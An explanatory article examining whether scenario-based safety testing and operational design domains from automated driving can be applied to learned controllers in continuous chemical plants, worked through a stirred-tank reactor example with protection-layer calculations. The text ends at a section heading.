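# Can the Safety Testing of Automated Driving Be Used for Learned Process Controllers?

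## What is being borrowed from automated driving, and for which controllers?

An automated driving system steers, brakes, accelerates and signals without a human driver. Before it goes on public roads, its developer has to argue that it is safe enough, and over roughly the past decade the car industry has developed a common way to do this. Developers state the conditions under which the system may drive, then test it on large catalogues of traffic situations, mostly in simulation. They measure how much of the range of possible situations these tests cover and estimate the remaining risk from situations nobody thought of.

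Chemical plants, boilers and water works also run under automatic control, and did so long before cars did. Their controllers hold temperatures, pressures, flows and levels near setpoints, which are values chosen by engineers or operators. Most follow a fixed rule that can be written as a one-line formula. Researchers have been trying to replace some of those rules with learned ones. In a learned controller, the rule for moving valves or setpoints comes from fitting to data or from training in simulation, for example by reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial, error and reward. Engineers usually cannot tell from reading such a rule what it will do in unusual conditions, so it has to be tested. The car industry has spent years and a good deal of money on testing systems of that kind.

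### From counting miles to testing scenarios

Fatal crashes are so rare that showing a car drives safely by counting its crashes would take billions of miles of driving. *Survey on Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Vehicles* (Riedmaier, Ponn and colleagues, 2020) judges this economically infeasible. *Scenario-based Verification and Validation of Automated Transportation Systems* (Neurohr and Möhlmann, 2022) points out that the count would also start again with every new or slightly modified version unless the developer had some further argument. Developers change driving software all the time, so a mileage total would probably be out of date before it was complete.

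Most of those miles would also be uneventful, since a car can drive on a motorway for a long time without meeting an event that tests it. Scenario-based testing drops the uneventful stretches and keeps the events. A scenario is a sequence of situations and events over time that a system must handle, such as another car cutting in. Riedmaier and colleagues say a scenario typically lasts around ten seconds, though they note that the field has no agreed duration.

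Simpler driver-assistance functions never needed this. Emergency braking, for instance, has to pass a few fixed tests. Riedmaier and colleagues doubt that fixed tests can work for a fully automated vehicle, because nobody can define the required behaviour for every conceivable situation, and because manufacturers could tune their systems to a small standard set. They also discuss shadow mode, in which the driving software runs in an ordinary car and receives the real sensor data but cannot brake or steer. Its weakness is that other road users react to what the human driver did, and they might have acted differently if the software had been driving.

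Another reason to test situations as well as parts is that a car can cause harm even when every component works, either because its designers never specified what to do in some situation or because its perception is not good enough for it. ISO 21448, the road-vehicle standard known as SOTIF (safety of the intended functionality), covers these hazards. Engineers call the gap in specification or limit in performance a functional insufficiency, and the condition that turns it into dangerous behaviour a triggering condition. A separate discipline, functional safety, deals with broken hardware and faulty code.

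### The chain of methods

The work starts with the operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions under which developers intend an automated system to operate, including the roads, speeds, weather, light and other traffic.

Engineers then collect scenarios that can occur inside it, from recorded traffic, expert knowledge or both, and describe them in increasing detail. Neurohr and Möhlmann give the example of a car hitting an obstacle on a two-lane motorway. The functional scenario describes the event in ordinary words. The logical scenario gives ranges: a speed of 100 to 150 km/h, lanes 3 to 3.75 metres wide, and the car and the obstacle both between 80 and 100 metres along the road, with the car behind the obstacle. The concrete scenario fixes every value (125 km/h, 3.75-metre lanes, the car at 80 metres, the obstacle at 92), and a simulator can run it. Some authors add an abstract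 level between the functional and logical ones, which states only the constraints that matter, in machine-readable form.

One logical scenario stands for a vast number of concrete ones, which keeps the catalogue manageable but means that someone has to decide which differences between concrete scenarios matter. In another example from Neurohr and Möhlmann, a test behind a red car adds little to the same test behind a yellow one. The usual measure of how much the chosen tests include is coverage, the share of a defined set of conditions, events or combinations that they contain. *Methodology for Test Case Allocation based on a Formalized ODD* (2025) identifies scale as the main difficulty, because designing, running and judging the tests takes a lot of computing and organisation.

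Most testing is done in simulation because, according to *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic* (2026), exhaustive testing on real roads would be costly, impractical and dangerous. Physical tests take place on proving grounds and public roads. Ideally, the whole system is tested in operation; *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) reports criticism of earlier approaches that stressed individual robotic components instead.

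Let $U$ be the set of all concrete scenarios inside the ODD. Testing checks the system on a finite subset of $U$, while falsification searches $U$ for a scenario in which the system breaks a safety requirement. Riedmaier and colleagues stress that a system that passes either one may still fail in scenarios that were not tried. Formal verification would rule this out with a mathematical proof that holds for every scenario in $U$, but when they wrote in 2020 it did not scale to systems this complex.

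Developers therefore have to combine verdicts on single scenarios into a statement about overall risk, which Riedmaier and colleagues count among the key challenges of the approach. Residual risk is the risk that remains after safety measures and testing. Part of it comes from unknown hazardous scenarios, in which the system behaves dangerously and which its developers have not identified. Because traffic keeps changing, no catalogue of scenarios is complete, and vehicles in service have to be monitored for events that the catalogue lacks.

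### What the UN rules of June 2026 require

Regulators have now written much of this chain into international rules. On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a United Nations body, voted for the first global rules on fully automated driving. The rules don't cover systems that only assist a driver. The forum voted twice on the same content because two treaties with different memberships govern vehicle rules, as The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) explains. Under the 1958 agreement, the text becomes UN Regulation No. 185, and a manufacturer with an approval from one member country can sell the vehicle in the others without further checks. Under the 1998 agreement, whose voters included the United States, Canada and China, the text becomes a Global Technical Regulation, without that mutual recognition. Each country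 then starts its own process to adopt some or all of the text, according to *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator.

Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. In a notice dated 30 July 2026, the United Nations (2026) gave the parties to the 1958 agreement six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them object, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027.

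The rules centre on the safety case, a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence meant to show that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The manufacturer must also run a safety management system, a set of company procedures for finding and controlling risks over the product's whole life, and have it audited. *UN automated driving regulation* (Gardner, 2026), a lawyer's summary written after the vote, adds that no single kind of test is enough, and that regulators expect simulation, track tests and real-world data together. The manufacturer has to show that its test environments, including simulators, are credible. Once the vehicles are on sale, it must keep monitoring them and report safety-related incidents and failures, and the vehicles must store the data an investigator would want.

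The rules set few numerical pass criteria. The law firm Sidley's commentary on the January draft, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), found no quantitative performance requirements. Japan's representative told the forum in March that the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service reporting than on strict test methods, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026).

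A plant owner could already write a safety case, because claims, arguments and evidence are not specific to roads. But there is no numerical threshold to copy. The rules' standard, a competent and careful human driver, has no clear equivalent in a plant, because a learned controller there would often replace another automatic controller rather than a person.

### How a continuous plant controls itself

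In a continuous process, material flows in and product flows out without a break. The aim is mostly to hold conditions steady or to move in an orderly way from one set of conditions to another. The operating envelope is the set of limits on temperature, pressure, flow, level and composition within which the plant is meant to run.

Feedback control does the holding. A sensor measures, say, a temperature; the controller compares the reading with the setpoint and moves a valve; the temperature responds; the sensor measures again. The standard rule is the PID controller (proportional, integral, derivative). With $e(t)$ for the gap between setpoint and measurement, it sets the valve to

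$$u(t) = K_P\,e(t) + K_I \int_0^t e(\tau)\,d\tau + K_D\,\frac{de(t)}{dt}$$

so that the valve responds to the present error, to the accumulated past error and to the speed at which the error is changing. An engineer tunes the three constants. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) gives two reasons why most controllers in the chemical industry are of this type: they are easy to install, and a plant near its steady state behaves almost linearly, which suits them. They do badly on strongly nonlinear processes that have no steady state in the desired range.

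Model predictive control works differently. The controller contains a mathematical model of the plant and uses it to look $N$ steps ahead. At each step it solves an optimisation problem, which Himmel, Matschek and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes*, write in a form close to this:

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}} \; \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left( \lVert x_i - x_s \rVert_Q + \lVert u_{i-1} - u_s \rVert_S \right)$$

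Here $x_i$ is the predicted state of the plant after $i$ steps, $u_{i-1}$ is the valve or heater setting that leads to it, $x_s$ and $u_s$ are the desired values, and the weights $Q$ and $S$ set how much each kind of deviation counts. The solution must satisfy the plant model and stay within limits on variables such as temperature and flow. The controller applies only the first move, $u_0$, then takes a new measurement and solves the problem again.

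Large plants combine these methods in layers. In the arrangement Himmel and colleagues describe, an upper layer picks the most profitable operating point every few hours or days. A supervisory layer, often model predictive control, steers the plant towards that point, and a regulatory layer of PID loops carries out the moves within seconds. Any of the three layers can use learning. A trained network can replace the predictive controller, choose the setpoints for the layers below, or supply only the plant model inside an otherwise conventional predictive controller. The last option is probably the easiest to examine, because the limits are still written in the optimisation problem, whereas a network that converts measurements directly into valve positions may have no written limits.

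Himmel and colleagues name safety requirements and lack of data among the main obstacles to using learned process controllers. Old records may no longer match the plant because equipment has aged, deposits have built up or engineers have changed the design. Gathering new data often means stopping production. Training in simulation is therefore appealing, but it raises concerns about what the simulator leaves out.

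### The layers around the controller

A plant controller works alongside operators, a shutdown system and relief devices. When something departs from normal operation and needs a response, which engineers call an upset, alarms sound in the control room and operators step in. *Unmanned and Autonomous Systems* (Borghesan, Zagorowska and Mercangöz) states that present automation cannot handle most abnormal events without operators, who usually have to decide in limited time and with incomplete information. If the operators fail to regain control, an independent shutdown system, called a safety instrumented system, is meant to bring the plant to a safe state when a limit is crossed. The last protection is relief devices, which are valves or bursting discs that open independently of the electronics when the pressure in a vessel gets too high.

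Engineers decide what protection a plant needs partly through a hazard and operability study (HAZOP). In this review, a team goes through the design section by section and asks what would happen if each flow, temperature, pressure or level were too high, too low, absent or reversed. The team records the causes, consequences and safeguards.

The usual definitions of vehicle autonomy assume that a human takes over when the automation can't continue. Borghesan and colleagues point out that if a remotely operated plant loses its communications link, the automation would instead have to take over from the human, or a local safety system would have to shut the plant down.

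### A reactor as the running example

In a stirred tank, for example, reactants flow in continuously, react and leave as product. The reaction releases heat, which is carried away by coolant running through a jacket around the tank wall. With too little cooling, the tank warms, the reaction speeds up and releases more heat, and the temperature can keep climbing, which engineers call thermal runaway. Too much cooling slows the reaction, so unreacted material accumulates and may react all at once when the tank warms up again. The feed also varies in flow, temperature and concentration, depending on what the units upstream deliver.

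A conventional design would control the reactor temperature with two PID loops in cascade. The outer loop compares the tank temperature with its setpoint and sets a target for the jacket temperature; the inner loop moves the coolant valve to reach that target. In the example, both loops are replaced by a neural network trained by reinforcement learning on a simulated tank. It takes the temperatures and the feed flow as inputs and sets the cooling flow. Operators still choose the tank's setpoint and respond to alarms, a separate shutdown system can stop the feed, and the vessel has a relief device. The tank is a standard teaching case, but the learned controller is invented for illustration.

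Suppose deposits slowly coat the jacket wall, so that the same coolant flow removes less heat, but the controller was trained in a simulator where the wall was always clean. An unusually concentrated feed then arrives. Every sensor, valve and line of code works as built, yet the controller supplies too little cooling. In road-safety terms, this is a functional insufficiency, and the concentrated feed is its triggering condition. Shadow mode might not have caught the problem. In that mode the network runs passively beside the old loops, so the tank responds to the cooling the old loops choose, and the records don't show what would have happened under the network's choices.

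So the resemblance holds, at least for this kind of failure. Few people have written directly about the separate question of whether the ODD, the scenario catalogue, the coverage measure and the estimate of residual risk can do for such a controller what they do for a car. Neurohr and Möhlmann expect scenario methods to spread to other fields, but they name only shipping, rail and health.

A plant owner could make two mistakes here. One is to copy a method whose assumptions fail in the plant. For instance, passing many tests built from ten-second events would be little evidence of safety if the danger came from deposits that built up on the jacket wall over months. The other is to reject the whole approach because plants differ from roads, and then let a trained network control the cooling without ever having written down the conditions it was trained for.

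## Can a process plant have an operational design domain?

Process plants have plenty of written limits, but these describe what the vessels and pipes can withstand or what the product requires. Nobody set them with a trained network in mind, although a process engineer reading an automotive ODD for the first time may think that plants have had one for decades.

### How developers write an ODD for a car

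The international standard ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023) sets out the format. The developer works through a hierarchy of attributes with three branches: scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements. Scenery is everything that stays in place, such as lanes, junctions and the road surface; traffic lights and movable bridges also count. Environmental conditions include weather, dust, light and data connectivity. Dynamic elements are the other road users and the vehicle itself. For each attribute, the developer states what the ODD includes, what it excludes and what it allows only under certain conditions, such as light rain at speeds below 80 km/h. The boundaries have to be objective, so that two people looking at the same road on the same day would agree whether it is inside the ODD.

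An ODD describes the conditions a system is built for, not the events that happen in them. A dry four-lane divided motorway can be an ODD, but a lorry cutting in on that motorway is part of a scenario. ISO calls for tests outside the ODD as well as inside it, to make sure that nobody can misuse the system in conditions it was not built for.

ASAM, an association of carmakers, suppliers and research institutes that writes data standards, has since released OpenODD, a format for writing ODDs that software can read and check (ASAM, 2025). In an earlier concept paper for the format, ASAM conceded that no list of attributes can be exhaustive. A developer can only make sure that every attribute on the chosen list has a clear boundary.

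ISO distinguishes the ODD from the target operational domain (the conditions where the vehicle will operate) and the current operational domain (the conditions around it at a given moment). The vehicle exits its ODD when current conditions fall outside it. ISO 34503 does not specify how the vehicle should detect this, but the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, requires the system to detect when an ODD condition no longer holds and to anticipate exits. The conditions it must recognise include rain and snow, time of day, light, fog, lane markings and the category of road. All of these are external to the vehicle, and a camera, a clock or a map can check most of them.

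The drafters of the UN rules disagreed about whether an ODD may also include conditions inside the vehicle. According to comments reprinted in Law Insider's *Operational Design Domain (ODD) definition*, China proposed a footnote limiting the term to the external environment. The United Kingdom objected that a maximum speed is part of an ODD and is not external, and the Netherlands agreed. The short definition in *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, from UNECE, the UN commission that hosts the vehicle forum, does not settle the question. ISO put the vehicle's internal aspects in an annex and called them operational design conditions. The disagreement is mostly about wording for a car, but it matters a great deal for a plant because so many of the relevant conditions are inside the equipment.

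### The limits a plant already has

Every continuous plant has an operating envelope. The closest equivalent to a formal ODD is probably the integrity operating window, covered in the American Petroleum Institute's recommended practice RP 584, *Integrity Operating Windows* (2021). The window sets upper or lower limits on process variables within which pressure equipment should reach its intended design life. Inspectioneering's *Managing an IOW Implementation Program from Development to Sustainment* (2024) shows it as a target range inside standard limits, with critical limits further out.

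The limits differ in how quickly someone has to react. In a guide for refineries, the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, AIChE (2020), gives examples of three kinds. Acidic water at the top of a crude-oil distillation column can corrode the metal fast, so acidity there has a critical limit, usually with an alarm. More sulphur in the feed speeds up corrosion above 260 °C, but in most cases slowly enough to plan a response, so sulphur has a standard limit. Nitrogen in the feed can end up in salts that pit the metal, but engineers cannot readily control it, so they only follow its trend. An automotive ODD does not grade its limits this way. A plant's ODD would benefit from doing so, since some conditions in a reactor drift over months and others change within a minute.

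Staff also measure some of these variables only through laboratory samples, which they take once a week for certain windows. The feed could leave its window and return between samples without appearing in any record. Inspectioneering observed that sites often define their windows without running a full programme to manage them, and that programmes lapse. An ODD for a learned controller could easily be neglected in the same way once the controller is approved.

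The larger difficulty is that integrity windows are designed to protect equipment. Chemical Engineering's *Implementing Integrity Operating Window Program* describes them as setting the acceptable variation before an asset begins to incur damage. A feed can fall within every window in the plant even if the network was never trained on it.

### Permitted conditions and trained conditions

Suppose the operating envelope of the example reactor allows tank temperatures from 70 to 95 °C, with a setpoint of 80 °C. If engineers trained the network on years of plant records, the data would cover only a small part of that range, because the old PID loops held the tank between perhaps 79 and 81 °C.

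Training in a simulator could instead extend the training region far beyond the envelope, because engineers might let the simulated tank run away to 150 °C so that the network learns what to avoid. But the simulator's jacket wall was always clean, so the training data cover only one value for deposits. Neither the training region nor the envelope contains the other, and defining the ODD as either one would be a mistake.

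A third boundary is how far outside its training data the controller still works. *A Systematic Approach for Controlling Processes Outside the Training Region* (2023) looks for this boundary experimentally. It fits a model to historical process data and uses a support vector machine, a statistical method for drawing boundaries in data, to mark out a domain of applicability within the training region. In the experiments, the controller started from random conditions at various distances outside that domain, and the farthest distance at which it still worked gave a margin, $\delta$. The paper treats the domain plus $\delta$ as the region where the controller could work.

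Beyond the margin the neural network fails for a specific reason. Each hidden neuron passes its input through an activation function, and many of these functions flatten out at the ends. With the common function tanh, an input of 3 gives 0.995 and an input of 4 gives 0.999, so the neuron hardly responds to the change. A network whose neurons have flattened in this way would predict that an ever hotter tank behaves much like a moderately hot one. The researchers replaced the flat part with a straight line. For a neuron whose input $\gamma$ has passed a boundary value $\gamma_b$, the output becomes

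$$\sigma(\gamma_b) + \sigma'(\gamma_b)\,(\gamma - \gamma_b)$$

where $\sigma$ is the activation function and $\sigma'$ its slope. They demonstrated the method on a continuous stirred-tank reactor with varying temperature, the same kind of equipment as the running example.

Linear extrapolation is still a guess, and because reaction rates rise roughly exponentially with temperature, it will tend to underestimate the heat released, which is the dangerous direction. The trials from random starting points seem more useful for an ODD, because they would work just as well on a network with no plant model inside it. A sensible ODD for a plant would cover only conditions that the envelope permits and in which engineers have evidence, from data or trials, that the controller works.

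### What aviation engineers changed

Aviation has faced a similar problem, since aircraft had flight envelopes long before they had machine learning. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023), by engineers from Thales, Airbus, NASA's Ames Research Center and elsewhere, describes ODDs through data instead of scenarios.

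They start with the operating conditions for the whole aircraft and allocate part of them to each layer of the system, down to the trained model. In their example, a learned function handles take-off at speeds up to Mach 0.4 and altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet. There are too few data on take-offs below sea level, so the model's own domain starts at sea level, and the surrounding system has to keep inputs outside that domain from reaching it. They add that heavy cargo aircraft can exceed Mach 0.4 on take-off, so service experience might show that the domain is too small.

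A plant could use this scheme almost unchanged. Start-up would be in the reactor's domain but not the network's. Kaakai and colleagues' parameter groups also fit a plant better than the road version does, because they include system health, which covers wear and failed sensors, alongside environmental and operational parameters. Catalyst age and wall deposits clearly belong in the system health group.

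They also name several ways in which data can mislead. An "inlier" is a value that lands inside the domain by mistake, as when a scaling error turns 20,000 feet into 2,000. A badly scaled temperature transmitter would cause the same problem in a plant. They suggest cross-checking against an independent input to catch such errors. "Novelty", which is harder to deal with, means data that lie inside the ODD as written but would fall outside it if it included one more parameter. In their example, the domain lists only altitude and speed, and the system responds wrongly to an ordinary-looking pair of values because the air is warmer than in the training data.

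The reactor with deposits on its jacket wall is a case of novelty if its ODD lists only flows and temperatures. Kaakai and colleagues warn that monitoring during operation may not detect novel data, because engineers who could detect the difference would have put it in the ODD. Even if engineers add wall deposits to the ODD, they may have no instrument that measures them.

### Deriving the domain from records

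Someone still has to choose the numbers. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, propose computing the ODD from records after the fact. Their method treats each recorded condition $x_i$ as an anchor with a bell-shaped zone of influence around it. A new condition $x$ gets an affinity $\alpha_i(x)$ between 0 and 1 for each anchor, depending on how close it is, and the method combines them as

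$$\alpha(x) = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(1-\alpha_i(x)\bigr)$$

If two records give affinities of 0.6 and 0.5 and all the others give zero, the total is $1 - 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.8$. The condition counts as inside the ODD if the total reaches a threshold. The researchers use held-out records to set this threshold so that only a chosen share of genuine records falls outside. If they also have examples of forbidden conditions, they shrink the zones near those examples until the examples score low enough.

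The simpler alternative is to draw the smallest convex shape around all the data, which also encloses any gaps in the middle. Christensen and colleagues compared the two on an aircraft collision-avoidance system, using points from a region they had excluded. The convex shape wrongly included 55% of them. Their method included 4%, and about 0.5% once they had supplied points from that region as forbidden examples. Such gaps occur in reactors, because a high feed flow and warm cooling water may each be harmless alone but dangerous together.

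Their method errs in the other direction. At the calibrated threshold, it recognised only 59% of the test conditions that belonged to the domain of the vertical collision-avoidance system, and 46% for the horizontal one, because the recordings did not cover large parts of either domain. It would probably do worse with records from a well-controlled reactor, which cluster around one temperature. The number of attributes also matters, and a reactor's ODD could easily have ten. In a sparse test with five dimensions, the overlap between the computed domain and the true one, at a fixed threshold, was at most 3% with the default zone width and reached 59% with another width.

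The most important limitation, which the researchers acknowledge, is that the computed domain reflects where data are dense, not which conditions are safe. If the old loops ran for a year with a badly coated jacket and nothing happened, the ODD would include those conditions. The researchers intend the result as one piece of evidence in a safety case, alongside expert judgement, and for a plant it can support little more than that.

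### An ODD for the example reactor

The table below is a first attempt based on expert judgement, and its values are invented. It assumes that the reaction also needs a catalyst, which stays in the tank and loses activity as it ages.

| Attribute | Inside the ODD | How the plant knows | What changes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed flow | 8 to 12 m³/h | Flow meter | Upstream units |
| Feed concentration | 1.8 to 2.2 mol/L | Laboratory sample every 8 hours | Upstream units |
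| Cooling-water supply temperature | 10 to 24 °C, but at most 20 °C when feed flow exceeds 11 m³/h | Sensor | Weather |
| Rate of change of feed flow | At most 0.5 m³/h per minute | Calculated from the flow meter | Upstream units |
| Tank temperature at switch-on | 78 to 82 °C | Two sensors | The previous controller |
| Catalyst age | 20 to 300 days | Maintenance log | Time and operating history |
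| Heat transfer through the jacket wall | At least 80% of the clean value | No direct measurement | Deposits |
| Operating mode | Normal production only; no start-up, shutdown or cleaning | Operator's selection | Operators |
| Sensors in service | Both tank sensors, jacket sensor and feed meter; none under maintenance | Control-system status | Faults and maintenance |

This would qualify as an ODD in form because it has inclusions, exclusions and a conditional entry, and most of its boundaries are objective. A plant owner has an advantage over a carmaker, since the target operational domain is one reactor on one site instead of a road network.

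But the table has a hole in it, which a short calculation exposes. At steady state the heat passing through the jacket wall is

$$Q = UA\,(T_{\text{tank}} - T_{\text{jacket}})$$

where $UA$ measures how easily heat crosses the wall. Suppose a clean wall has a $UA$ of 12.5 kW per degree, and the jacket must remove 500 kW at a feed of 10 m³/h and 2.0 mol/L. The jacket then has to be 40 degrees colder than the tank, so at 80 °C in the tank it runs at 40 °C. Now take the upper limits for feed, 12 m³/h and 2.2 mol/L, and assume the heat rises in proportion, to 660 kW. With the wall at 80% of its clean value, the jacket must be 66 degrees colder than the tank, which means 14 °C. The ODD allows cooling water at 20 °C in these conditions. Every attribute is within its range and no controller, learned or otherwise, could hold the temperature.

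Separate ranges cannot express this. The ODD needs an extra condition that relates the attributes to each other, for example that the jacket temperature required by the formula must stay at least 5 degrees above the cooling water temperature. ISO's conditional entries allow such a rule, but applying it in operation is harder because it depends on $UA$, which the plant does not measure.

### Detecting an exit

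Some of the conditions in the table are easy to monitor. Software can compare feed flow, water temperature, operating mode and sensor status with their limits every second, much as a car checks for rain. It can also anticipate some exits from the domain, because upstream operators can announce a change of feed and the date of the catalyst's 300th day is known in advance. Feed concentration is harder to monitor because it is sampled only every eight hours. A sample may reveal an exit that happened hours earlier, by which time a reactor could already have overheated.

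The wall is the worst case because the controller's corrections mask the problem. As deposits build up, the controller sends more coolant and the tank stays at 80 °C. With the wall at 80% of its clean value and the normal 500 kW to remove, the only visible difference is that the jacket runs at 30 °C instead of 40 °C. An operator watching the tank temperature would see no change as the plant reached the limit of the ODD and passed it.

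So the monitor should watch how hard the controller is cooling the reactor. This helps, but the same readings can occur inside and outside the ODD. Suppose the feed flow is normal, the tank is at 80 °C and the jacket is at 28 °C. If the feed has its usual concentration, the wall's heat transfer coefficient is at 77% of its clean value and the reactor has left its ODD. If the feed is at its richest permitted concentration, the jacket is removing 550 kW, the coefficient is at 85% and the reactor is still inside. The monitor can't distinguish the two cases until the next laboratory result arrives.

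A cautious engineer could declare an exit from the ODD whenever the readings are consistent with one. Without knowing the concentration, the engineer would have to assume the leanest permitted feed, which gives 450 kW, and set the alarm to sound once the jacket was more than 45 degrees colder than the tank. With a rich feed, the alarm would sound after the wall had lost only about 2% of its heat transfer, so operators would soon learn to ignore it. A better solution is to install a flow meter on the coolant line, with temperature sensors at its inlet and outlet. These would give $Q$ directly and remove most of the ambiguity, at least while the reactor is close to steady. Engineers should therefore write the ODD before the plant finalizes its list of sensors.

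Better software alone would not solve this. Christensen and colleagues point out that their affinity falls smoothly as conditions move away from the data, so it could trigger graded warnings before the plant leaves its domain. That would suit slow drift well, but an affinity calculated from tank temperature and feed flow will not respond to deposits that affect neither. Cars also face hidden conditions, such as ice under fresh snow, so the difference is one of degree, but a reactor's hidden conditions include those that determine how much cooling is available.

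The controller also changes some of the conditions that its own ODD describes. An automated car cannot change most of its ODD attributes, such as rain. Speed is the main exception, as the British drafters noticed. A reactor controller, however, constantly changes the tank temperature. If the ODD required 78 to 82 °C throughout operation, any failure to hold that temperature would count as an exit from the ODD, and the developer could claim that the controller had never failed inside it. The table therefore limits the temperature only at switch-on. After that, the controller is responsible for holding the temperature, and a departure from the range counts as a failure.

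Unreacted material in the tank raises the same difficulty, and the table leaves it out. A controller that overcools the reactor lets this material accumulate, which may take the reactor into conditions far from any in the controller's training while the feed, the water and the sensors all stay within their limits. The table should have a row for unreacted material, but the plant would need some way to estimate the amount, and the developer would have to treat an amount outside the limits as a possible fault of the controller.

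## What protects the plant when the controller fails or leaves its domain?

A car that leaves its ODD has to bring itself to a stop. The example reactor, by contrast, already has equipment that engineers installed because they expected the controller to fail sooner or later. That equipment changes what tests of a learned controller have to show.

### How an automated vehicle gets out of trouble

A vehicle must reach a minimal risk condition when it comes to the boundary of its ODD or when a fault prevents it from driving. The European Commission regulation defines this condition as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. The vehicle should normally brake no harder than 4 m/s² and stop in the safest place it can reach. If the fault affects the brakes or steering, the vehicle must use whatever performance remains. A remote operator may request the stop but may not drive the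 vehicle.

The quality of the stop varies widely. GlobalAutoRegs records examples from the drafting of the UN rules that range from stopping in the lane to finding the nearest parking spot. ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2024) sets minimum requirements for the two simplest manoeuvres, a straight stop and a stop within the lane.

Several recent papers argue that stopping may not be enough. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) points out that the idea assumes that less motion means less risk and that the surroundings can adapt to a stationary vehicle. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) argues that a manoeuvre carried out without analysing the surroundings should not be called a minimal risk manoeuvre, even if it ends well. According to *Automated vehicles* (2026), planning often ends with the stop, although the vehicle's next action still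 has to be decided. For example, a car on the hard shoulder may be slightly above the accepted level of risk. It could wait there, move slowly to a better place or rejoin the traffic once the original problem has gone.

Developers can add spare brakes and computers, but these are all in the same vehicle, and the automated system has to use them correctly when it is in difficulty. So tests of an automated vehicle have to cover how the system brings the vehicle to safety as well as how it drives.

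### Multiplying the layers

A separate shutdown system can protect the example reactor without relying on the network. Suppose this system has its own temperature sensor, logic and valve on the feed line. When the tank temperature exceeds 95 °C, it stops the feed and opens the cooling fully, whatever the network is doing. If that fails and the pressure rises, the relief device opens.

Engineers rate such a layer by its probability of failure on demand, the chance that it does not work when it is needed. IEC 61511, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for safety instrumented systems in the process industry, sorts shutdown functions into four levels by this probability. In the first edition (IEC, 2003), functions at the lowest level fail between once in 10 and once in 100 demands, and each higher level reduces the probability of failure by a factor of ten.

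Let $d$ be the number of dangerous upsets a year, counting only those that would burst the vessel if nothing intervened. The frequency of bursts is then

$$f = d \times P(\text{shutdown fails, given the upset}) \times P(\text{relief fails, given both})$$

If the controller causes 0.1 dangerous upsets a year, and the shutdown system and the relief device each fail once in 100 demands, then $f = 0.1 \times 0.01 \times 0.01 = 0.00001$ a year, or one burst in 100,000 years. A mediocre controller with two decent protective devices therefore has a lower burst rate than anyone could demonstrate for the controller alone.

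The two figures of 0.01 describe how each layer performs in general, not how it performs given the upset, so engineers may multiply them only if the upset and the earlier failures do not make the next failure more likely. The table shows what happens when a learned controller changes one thing at a time.

| Case | Calculation | Bursts a year |
|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 | 0.00001 |
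| Ten times as many upsets | 1 × 0.01 × 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Shared temperature sensor, which starts one upset in five | 0.08 × 0.01 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 1 × 0.01 | 0.00021 |
| One upset in 100 is of a kind that neither layer can stop | 0.099 × 0.01 × 0.01 + 0.001 × 1 × 1 | 0.00101 |

In the shared-sensor case, the network and the shutdown system read the same instrument. When it sticks at 80 °C, the network supplies too little cooling and the reading does not trigger the shutdown system. The shutdown system's probability of failure for those upsets is therefore 1, so sharing one sensor adds about twice as much risk as a tenfold increase in upsets. IEC allows the two systems to share a device only if the owner can show that a failure of the control system does not compromise the shutdown function.

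The case in the last row is even worse, and a general reliability figure for the protection layers would not reveal it. For example, a controller might overcool the tank until unreacted material accumulates. Stopping the feed does not remove the material already in the tank, and engineers may have sized the relief device for a smaller release of gas.

More frequent upsets are the easiest of these problems to fix, at least in theory. A failure in a shutdown system usually goes unnoticed until a test or a real upset. If such failures occur at a rate of $\lambda$ per year and staff test the system every $\tau$ years, it is broken for roughly $\lambda\tau/2$ of the time on average. With 0.02 failures a year and a yearly test, that gives the 0.01 in the table. Testing ten times as often would cut this to 0.001 and bring the burst frequency back to 0.00001.

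Guidance from HSE, the British Health and Safety Executive, leads to about the same schedule. Its rule of thumb is that the test interval should be at most a tenth of the time between demands. A plant with one expected upset in ten years could test annually, but one with an expected upset every year would have to test about every five weeks. At more than one demand a year, HSE no longer treats the system as low-demand, and engineers have to rate it by failures per hour instead. The extra tests take labour, and they help only with faults that a test can reveal.

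### What independence requires

A layer needs more than separate hardware to be independent. HSE also looks for shared power, cable routes, maintenance procedures and personnel. IEC gives the example of a relief valve that plugs for the same reason as a sensor. In the reactor with deposits on its jacket wall, the material that reduces the cooling might also collect in the relief line. This slow buildup would then both start the upset and disable a layer that should contain it.

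Active protection, such as emergency cooling, also depends on electricity and water. HSE warns that in heat-releasing reactions the loss of a single utility can start the hazard. A power cut could stop the normal and emergency coolant pumps at once. The shutdown system in the example is safer against a power cut if a spring closes the feed valve when the power fails, but full cooling still needs water.

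Running a second copy of the network on a spare computer would add very little protection. HSE considers identical control processors that monitor each other extremely vulnerable to failing from a single cause, and if the network has learned a wrong response, both copies would fail together every time.

The controller and the protection system also need to be separated in software. *Why Protecting the AI Is Not the Same as Protecting the Process* (Koelemij, 2026) argues that an AI system may optimise a plant but must not protect it, and should have no way to change trip settings, suppress safety functions or bypass a safeguard. Koelemij is an automation practitioner and offers this as a principle, not as the result of a study, but the shared-sensor row shows how easily the calculation fails without such separation. A network with permission to raise the trip limit from 95 to 100 °C would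 affect both factors in the calculation.

### The limit on claims for an ordinary controller

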